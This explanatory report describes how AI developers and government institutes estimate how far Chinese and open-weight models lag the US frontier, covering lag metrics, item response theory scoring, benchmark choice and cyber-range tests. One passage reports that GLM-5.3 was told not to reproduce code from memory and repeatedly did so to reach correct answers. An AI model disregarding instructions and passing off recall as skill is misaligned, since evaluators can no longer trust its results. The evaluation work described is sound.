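# How AI developers and governments estimate the pace of rivals' capability gains

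## What is being estimated, by whom and for what decisions

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the governments that watch them, regularly estimate how far behind a rival is and how long it will stay behind. Most of these estimates concern large AI models, the systems underneath chatbots and coding assistants. Most compare the United States with China, though two companies in the same city can also estimate each other's progress. A new model release is usually the prompt. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3, which beat some recent American models on most of the tests that Moonshot published. This renewed the argument over whether China had caught up. An official deciding on chip exports, or a company head deciding whether to hold a new model back for more safety work, needs to know how far behind the rival is and when it will have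 the capabilities the leader has today.

Most published figures are answers to the first question, but many of the decisions depend on the second. Using one in place of the other causes much confusion.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as physics problems or software bugs to fix, used to compare models. A model's score is usually the percentage it completes correctly. A model can be strong on one benchmark and weak on another, so some organisations combine many benchmarks into an index. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores about 158.

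The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Outsiders normally see only the *public frontier*, the best models that developers have released. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), points out that Anthropic's employees had access to some version of it from 24 February. A rival measuring itself against released models just before the launch was therefore using a standard about six weeks out of date.

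The *capability gap* is the difference between two developers' scores on the same scale on the same date. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now.

Suppose the leader scores 160 today and the follower 148, a gap of 12 points. If the leader has been gaining 3 points a month, it stood at 148 four months ago, so the lag is four months. But if the follower gains only 1 point a month, it needs a year to get to 160. "Four months behind" would be a true headline, and a minister who took it to mean that the rival would have today's best model in four months would be wrong by eight. Other speeds give quite different answers for the same 12 points:

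| Leader's recent pace | Follower's pace from now on | Gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points a month | 1 point a month | 12 points | 4 months | 12 months |
| 3 points a month | 6 points a month | 12 points | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1 point a month | 3 points a month | 12 points | 12 months | 4 months |

For a given gap, the lag depends only on how fast the leader covered it, and the catch-up time depends only on how fast the follower will cover it. Because real leaders keep improving, whether the follower ever draws level depends on the difference in their speeds, which the mathematical models address. Analysts mostly publish the lag because it needs only past scores. Catch-up time is a forecast, so it requires assumptions about the follower's future chips, staff and methods.

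Kimi K3 illustrates both numbers. On the ECI, scaling01 placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Mythos Preview scored higher, at an estimated 161. If their trends continued, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, would each reach that score in late December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos's release. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave March 2027, or 11 months after the release. Counting instead from Kimi K3's announcement, which is closer to the definition above, gives a little over five months on the company trends and nearly eight on the national one. The choice of starting date matters less than the uncertainty in the forecast, since the 90% range for the national trend alone ran from the end of December 2026 to the middle of June 2027.

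Converting a gap in points into a lag in months also requires judgment. Developers release a model every few weeks or months, so scores rise in jumps and two rivals rarely have the same score. An analyst can count back to the leader's model that scored just above the rival's, count back to the one that scored just below, or fit smooth lines through both sides' scores and measure the time between the lines. For Kimi K3, the neighbouring models gave the 4.4 to 5.3 months above, and the lines gave 6.1. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. Converting that gap into a lag requires knowing how fast scores on that scale have been rising.

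### Open weights, compute and distillation

An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. A *closed* model's parameters stay with its developer, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. The best American models are closed, and many of the leading Chinese ones are open-weight. Comparisons of open with closed models therefore often involve the same models as comparisons of China with the United States, but the two can give different results.

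Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 index points and by an average of four months. It also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. The measured lag is probably shorter partly because the frontier rises in jumps. If a follower scores just below the level the leader reached in a large jump, its lag is counted only from the date of that jump.

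*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI. It depends mainly on the number and quality of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia dominates that market. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. *Diffusion* is the spread of methods and capabilities from leader to followers, by routes that include distillation, published papers, hiring and theft.

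A developer with less compute than its rivals can try to invent better methods, copy theirs, or train on their models' outputs. Epoch AI argues that only invention offers a chance of overtaking them, since the other two mainly help a follower keep up. Even for keeping up, copying and training on outputs matter only if they help the follower more than the leader. If both gain equally from a method, a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold. This is one reason a short lag is weak evidence that the follower is about to overtake the leader.

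### Who makes the estimates, and for what

AI companies estimate their rivals' progress to decide when to release a model and how long to spend making it safe. Some have written such estimates into their safety policies. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a public statement of safety commitments, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must therefore forecast how soon rivals will catch up, and the promise does not apply if the evidence about them is unclear. The policy acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to make this judgment. It also requires an analysis of competitors'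 capabilities and safeguards when the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that others pose the same risk anyway.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy, the reasoning is that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind and leave less responsible developers in the lead. Under a related clause from April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it undertakes to confirm first that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

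Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since tied a much larger decision to the same estimate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the industry should slow the rate at which models improve, because even "an extra year or two" before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a GovAI researcher who studies Chinese AI, Amodei also writes that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. Published estimates of that lead range from about four to nine months, which is less than the time Amodei wants. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's proposals for making up the difference include restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China,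 better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation.

Governments estimate rivals' progress with export controls in mind. Under its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration has instructed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the standards agency NIST, to evaluate advanced Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. The controls have been both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its second most powerful chip, the H200, with conditions. By late November the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that China's lag, three to six months by a September estimate, might grow to as much as nine. Export controls affect the progress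 that officials are trying to measure, so acting on an estimate can make it out of date.

A small lag can be used to support different policies. The White House adviser David Sacks said in June 2025 that Chinese models were "three to six months behind" and used this to argue against overly strict controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the experts interviewed for PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, calls export controls Washington's only way to slow China down. Anthropic similarly describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models and urges the United States not to make catching up easier. It competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, and Nvidia profits from selling to them, so readers should consider those interests when judging either company's estimates.

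The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses the estimate to judge how long defenders of computer networks have to prepare. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can strip out its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Defenders therefore have from the time a closed model becomes good at hacking until an open one does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026 and concluded that this window is short. Strictly, the window is the time open models will take to catch up, and the measured lag is only a proxy for it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. Defenders will have longer than the lag suggests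 if those jumps are hard to repeat, and less time if closed models are successfully distilled or stolen.

Intelligence agencies estimate rivals' capabilities for military planners, mostly in secret, but public testimony gives some idea of what they examine. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's top models lagged by several months or more, that its military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and offence, and that its policymakers aim more for wide use across the economy than for artificial general intelligence. A planner who compared only each side's best models would miss that last point.

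Research groups and independent forecasters don't produce their estimates for any single decision, but other people use them. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. PolitiFact used the same figure in January 2026 when it rated President Trump's claim of leading China "by a lot" half true. Forecasters such as scaling01 predict dates, which a measured lag doesn't provide.

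### Three separate questions

Trump's claim is hard to assess because public debate doesn't distinguish between how good a rival's best model is, how fast the rival is improving, and whether being ahead would matter.

Tests can show a fair amount about how capable a released model is, but the results depend heavily on which tests are used. CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks its developer selected implied a gap of about two months. A model can also match the frontier in programming while trailing it in mathematics.

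Estimating how fast a developer is improving requires measurements at several dates, since it is easy to mistake a strong new model for fast improvement. In scaling01's ECI trends from July 2026, Moonshot was gaining about 14 points a year, roughly the same as OpenAI, while Anthropic was gaining 25. At those rates, Moonshot would keep pace with OpenAI and lose ground to Anthropic, although people were talking that month about China catching up. AISI looked only at hacking and found that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Both findings can be right because they compare different models on different abilities.

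Benchmarks cannot show whether a lead matters. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which takes for granted that it does. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it will last, and how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination. Domination would require a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will before rivals can respond. An estimate of how many months a rival lags does not establish that the lead is that large.

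Qian went to Washington and asked people who wanted a bigger lead how big would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. In Qian's view, the fear of losing no longer matches the measurements, and it persists because people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that does not make up for its lack of advanced chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a different reason to care less about how many months ahead the United States is. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, which allows faster research and far more AI at work, whereas a few months' lead in research could vanish overnight through distillation or stolen weights. If that is right,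 the lead in months is a poor guide to how much the United States can slow down without losing its advantage. But the argument depends on the chip advantage lasting, and predicting whether it will also requires estimating a rival's progress.

The most direct evidence comes from tests of released models. Government institutes run their own tests, and public indices and leaderboards combine test scores, often with conflicting results. Counts of chips, power, talent and money help in estimating what a rival could build next. For systems that outsiders can't test, the evidence comes from intelligence reports and signs of copying. Predicted dates come from company heads and officials, surveys, forecasting tournaments, trend lines and scenarios, and many of those dates have passed, so the predictions can be checked. Mathematical models are used to calculate how long a lead lasts under stated assumptions.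 The archives of weapons intelligence contain older estimates of rivals' capabilities, which historians can compare with what the rivals really had. Comparing software with physical weapons helps in judging how fast followers catch up and whether a lead can decide a conflict.

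## Government tests of rivals' released models

Developers choose which of a new model's scores to publish. CAISI and AISI pick their own tests and run Chinese and American models through them under similar conditions. CAISI also converts the scores into months of lag. A figure such as "eight months" depends on choices made at nearly every step of that conversion.

### From test answers to months

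Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's help. CAISI downloads the parameters and runs the model on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. It then checks that it installed the model correctly by reproducing a score the developer published. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When CAISI measures the capabilities of closed American models, it uses versions with the outer safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to write a hacking tool would otherwise appear unable to write one.

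Many of the tasks require the model to act as an *agent*, which means it runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Models usually solve more if they can work for longer, so CAISI gives all of them the same budget of *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) counts each token the model writes in full and each distinct token it reads as 0.23 of a token, then adds 0.02 for every token it reads, including repeats. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are distinct, therefore uses 830,000 tokens of its budget. That is within the 1 million that CAISI allows for a hacking challenge but over the 500,000 it allows for fixing a software bug.

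Models learn from internet text, which may include the questions and answers of any public test. CAISI therefore includes some *held-out* tests, whose questions are not public. In spring 2026 it had two. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which the model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2's abstract reasoning puzzles, which only a few outside organisations may have seen.

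To combine the results, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory (IRT), which testing specialists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question. In the simplest version, the *one-parameter logistic model*, a model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

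A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures, which in May 2026 covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. The three mathematics tests together therefore counted as much as the one abstract reasoning test.

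The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the two abilities. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point difference means tenfold odds, and a difference of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a certain task 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. Dividing by 14 gives V4 Pro odds of about 0.28 to 1, or a 22% chance.

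On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 98% of the time, the same calculation gives V4 Pro 78%. The gap shrinks from 58 percentage points to 20 even though the 460-point difference is unchanged, which is why easy tests make rivals look closer than they are. The odds ratio applies to single tasks, and scores on a whole benchmark give a smaller one because a benchmark mixes tasks that are easy for both models with tasks that neither can do. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro was 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times V4 Pro's. The formula also gives each model a single ability, so it cannot represent a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking.

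CAISI plots ability against time and draws a straight line for each country. A model counts towards the line only if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. In the July 2026 assessment, CAISI started the lines at the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to support step-by-step reasoning. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines at a chosen level of ability. This gave a lag of about eight months for V4 Pro. GPT-5, the American model nearest to it in ability, was also about eight months old.

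If the lines have different slopes, the lag depends on the score at which one measures it. Suppose the American line rises by 60 points a month and the Chinese line by 40, and the Chinese line reaches 800 points eight months after the American line. The American line takes another four months to reach 1040 and the Chinese line takes another six, so the lag at 1040 is ten months.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the choice of tests

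CAISI's earlier reports compared models' benchmark scores. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap between the American and DeepSeek models was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the best DeepSeek model tested.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, both models solved 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5. The improvement was more than modest on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. On problems from a mathematics competition for high-school students, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5. Whether Moonshot appeared to have caught up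 therefore depended on the subject tested.

The figure in months came with DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and so did the disagreement over whether the lag was eight months or two. DeepSeek's technical report made V4 Pro look about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI's scores on seven of the nine benchmarks it published show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
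|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate) |
| PortBench (held out) | Translating programs | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |

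V4 Pro scores about the same as Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests, but 14 to 17 points lower on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report did not include.

Two of those three tests are private, which makes their results hard for a developer to dispute. DeepSeek cannot check whether the tasks in PortBench are fair, and as of May CAISI had not yet published the detailed description of the test that it had promised. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which is public. This is some evidence that the poor results were not caused by the tests being private, although CAISI tested V4 Pro on only part of that benchmark and estimated the rest with IRT.

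The results on the two programming tests illustrate the argument for keeping test problems secret. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, so some difference between these gaps is expected, but a difference remains after converting the scores to odds. Opus 4.6's odds of success were roughly 1.3 times V4 Pro's on the public test and 1.9 times on the private one. Training on public problems could produce this pattern, but so could a real weakness at long, unfamiliar tasks, and the scores alone cannot distinguish the two.

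A later test of another Chinese model gives the first explanation some support. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security research firm Irregular told Z.ai's GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way, and it is hard to distinguish such recall from skill with a public test.

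CAISI also has an interest in the result. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said of the September 2025 report that it was clear "American AI dominates". CAISI's main protection against bias is committing to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it cannot drop the ones on which a Chinese model does well. The list could still favor American models from the start. In the May report, one set of abstract puzzles apparently carried a fifth of the total weight because it was the only test listed in its domain.

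In September 2025 CAISI reported that one American model was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in that comparison because CAISI excluded those that performed much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged much more per token. CAISI also left out two benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, for technical reasons.

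AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, an older frontier model that performs about as well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28 at advertised prices, a 45-fold difference. CAISI's comparison is more useful for a company choosing between cheap models, while AISI's is more useful for estimating how many attacks a rival could afford to attempt.

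### Two institutes test hacking ability

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July. Overall, the model was about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In hacking, it was level with Opus 4.6, from February, which implies a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. On PortBench, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

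Part of the drop in CAISI's estimated lag, from eight months in May to six in July, may come from a change in the benchmarks rather than from catching up. The July calculation used 15 benchmarks and no longer included the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done poorly.

AISI's July study is the best check on CAISI's hacking result, because a different government ran it with different tests. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. It graded 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. Both institutes matched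 GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, so American bias is unlikely to explain CAISI's figure.

AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro, which had lagged by five months on the short tasks, did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier in hacking.

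AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months therefore covers two kinds of work, short tasks and cyber ranges. The lag was longer on the ranges, where a model had to keep a plan going through work that would take a person many hours. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan. But real attacks resemble the ranges more than the short tasks, so the longer figure still matters to defenders.

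Both institutes may underrate the Chinese models. Getting a model's best performance through better instructions, tools or software is known as *elicitation*, and it can take weeks. AISI made no special effort to do this and says its results are probably slightly too low for open models. When it gave the models more working time, at 50 million tokens per task, and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

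CAISI ran most of its agent tests with one general-purpose agent program, and for mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower, so a few lines of instructions can change scores by as much as the gap between two competing models. Better prompts or agent programs would shorten the measured lag only if they helped the Chinese models more than the American ones.

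UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, a week after its announcement on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap.

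The difference was largest at the most serious level, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. These step counts are not proportional to ability because, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out, the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten in earlier tests. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems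 once someone had given it access.

The joint report places Kimi K3 on the same kind of chart as the earlier models, but with much wider error bars because its score on that chart comes from ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench scores also depend on how the test is run. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2, three percentage points lower than in the joint report and well outside the stated margin of error.

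### Whether followers repeated the jumps of spring 2026

AISI warned about the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because the models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had matched all came out in February 2026 or earlier. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

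Evidence on whether Chinese developers could do the same came within weeks. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's own results again looked better than the government's. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* reports that GLM-5.3 scored above two of the newest American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the CyberGym benchmark but did less well on other security and coding tests.

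In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking and, according to The Straits Times, put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before GLM-5.3's release was late April, soon after Mythos Preview appeared.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own comparison, in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. If that is right, a follower nearly repeated one of the spring jumps in under five months, at least in writing attacks on known flaws. Evidence that a Chinese model is dangerous helps Anthropic's case for tighter restrictions, but the company had little commercial reason to report that a rival had nearly matched its own restricted model.

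Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement. It measured GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The joint test of Kimi K3 in July had suggested that Chinese developers were far from this kind of work, but by the end of August one of them had released a model that could do it.

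Long attacks remained harder for GLM-5.3. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different set. The lag also seems to be longer outside hacking. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

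## Public indices and leaderboards, and why they disagree

CAISI's May 2026 calculation covered 35 models. Public indices and leaderboards cover hundreds and often add a new model within a day of its launch, so they supply many of the figures in the news. Those figures can be hard to reconcile. In October 2026, China Daily put the gap between Chinese and American models at around 3%. In late November, Tom's Hardware cited an index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, alongside Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. New models came out between the two reports, but much of the disagreement comes from how organisations produce the scores and how people read them.

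### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

No single benchmark can compare models released years apart, because old models score close to zero on new tests and new models score close to 100% on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links tests through the models that took several of them. Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. B's two scores indicate how much harder the new test is, which puts A and C on the same scale. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for the ECI.

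The method resembles CAISI's use of item response theory, but it works with a model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on each task:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The slope, α, is steeper for a benchmark whose tasks are about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard tasks. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores.

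On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives them scores of 23%, 82% and 88%. If the difficulty is 0.5 instead, GPT-4 scores 96% and both o3 and GPT-5 score 99.8%, so the easier benchmark cannot distinguish o3 from GPT-5.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to zero, while the published ECI is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so it makes no sense to call a model with 150 points "15% better" than one with 130.

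Like CAISI's formula, this one gives each model a single ability score, but the score predicts other measurements fairly well. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, the software test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A developer that concentrates on programming will therefore look stronger in an index that contains more programming tests.

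The scores also change as results accumulate. In October 2025, Epoch AI scored Moonshot's July 2025 model, Kimi K2, 9.3 points below o3. In its May 2026 data, the gap was 6.7 points. That 2.6-point revision equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

### Epoch AI's lag figures

Epoch AI gets the seven-month average for Chinese models by averaging daily lags. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. No Chinese model passed o3, released in April 2025, until Kimi K2.5 did in January 2026.

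Epoch AI has also measured open-weight models against the best models of any kind, twice, with slightly different rules:

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months | – |
| Open-weight models and the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (headline figure: 3) | 7 points |
| Open-weight models and the frontier | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |

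The one-month difference between the last two rows is not good evidence that the lag grew. The earlier average covers almost three years, and its 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months easily includes the later average. The earlier period also includes several weeks in 2024 when there was no lag, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini. Llama is American, so it shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one, which is probably part of the reason the open-weight average is half the Chinese average.

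The six-to-seven-month lag reported for GLM-5.3 in November 2026 is close to China's average lag on this index since 2023.

### Three readings of one lag

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the ECI. No American model had exactly that score. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and later releases barely improved on it until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. The lag depends on where the count starts:

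| Where the count starts | Date | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The American model just above (Gemini 3 Pro) | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| The American model just below (GPT-5) | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 | Mid-September 2025 | 7.0 months |

The line is a simple substitute for a full statistical fit. Kimi K2.6 scores 1.6 points higher than GPT-5, which is about six weeks of progress at the line's pace.

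An advocate of export controls could truthfully quote 8.4 months and an opponent 5.0. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the lag is growing. But these lines depend on the type of curve the analyst chooses, and they hide sudden changes of pace. For example, if a follower has just made a real breakthrough, its old scores still pull its line down.

The estimated lag also depends on how ties are defined. In its 2026 calculation, Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as tied with a leader unless the leader is better by a statistically significant margin. If Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-5.2 models counted as tied with Kimi K2.6, the lag would be measured from 5 February 2026, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and would be 2.4 months. Averaged over all the days in the period, Epoch AI's estimate is four months with its tie rule and six months if the open-weight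 model's score must be strictly higher.

Allowing ties makes sense because the scores are uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, equivalent to about nine months of progress at the frontier. Much of that uncertainty is common to all models, since an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the score of every model tested on it. To compare two models, Epoch AI therefore draws many random samples from the benchmark scores, refits the whole index to each sample and compares the models within each refit, so the shared errors largely cancel.

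### Percentages of a score

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people read two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The American model was rated 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

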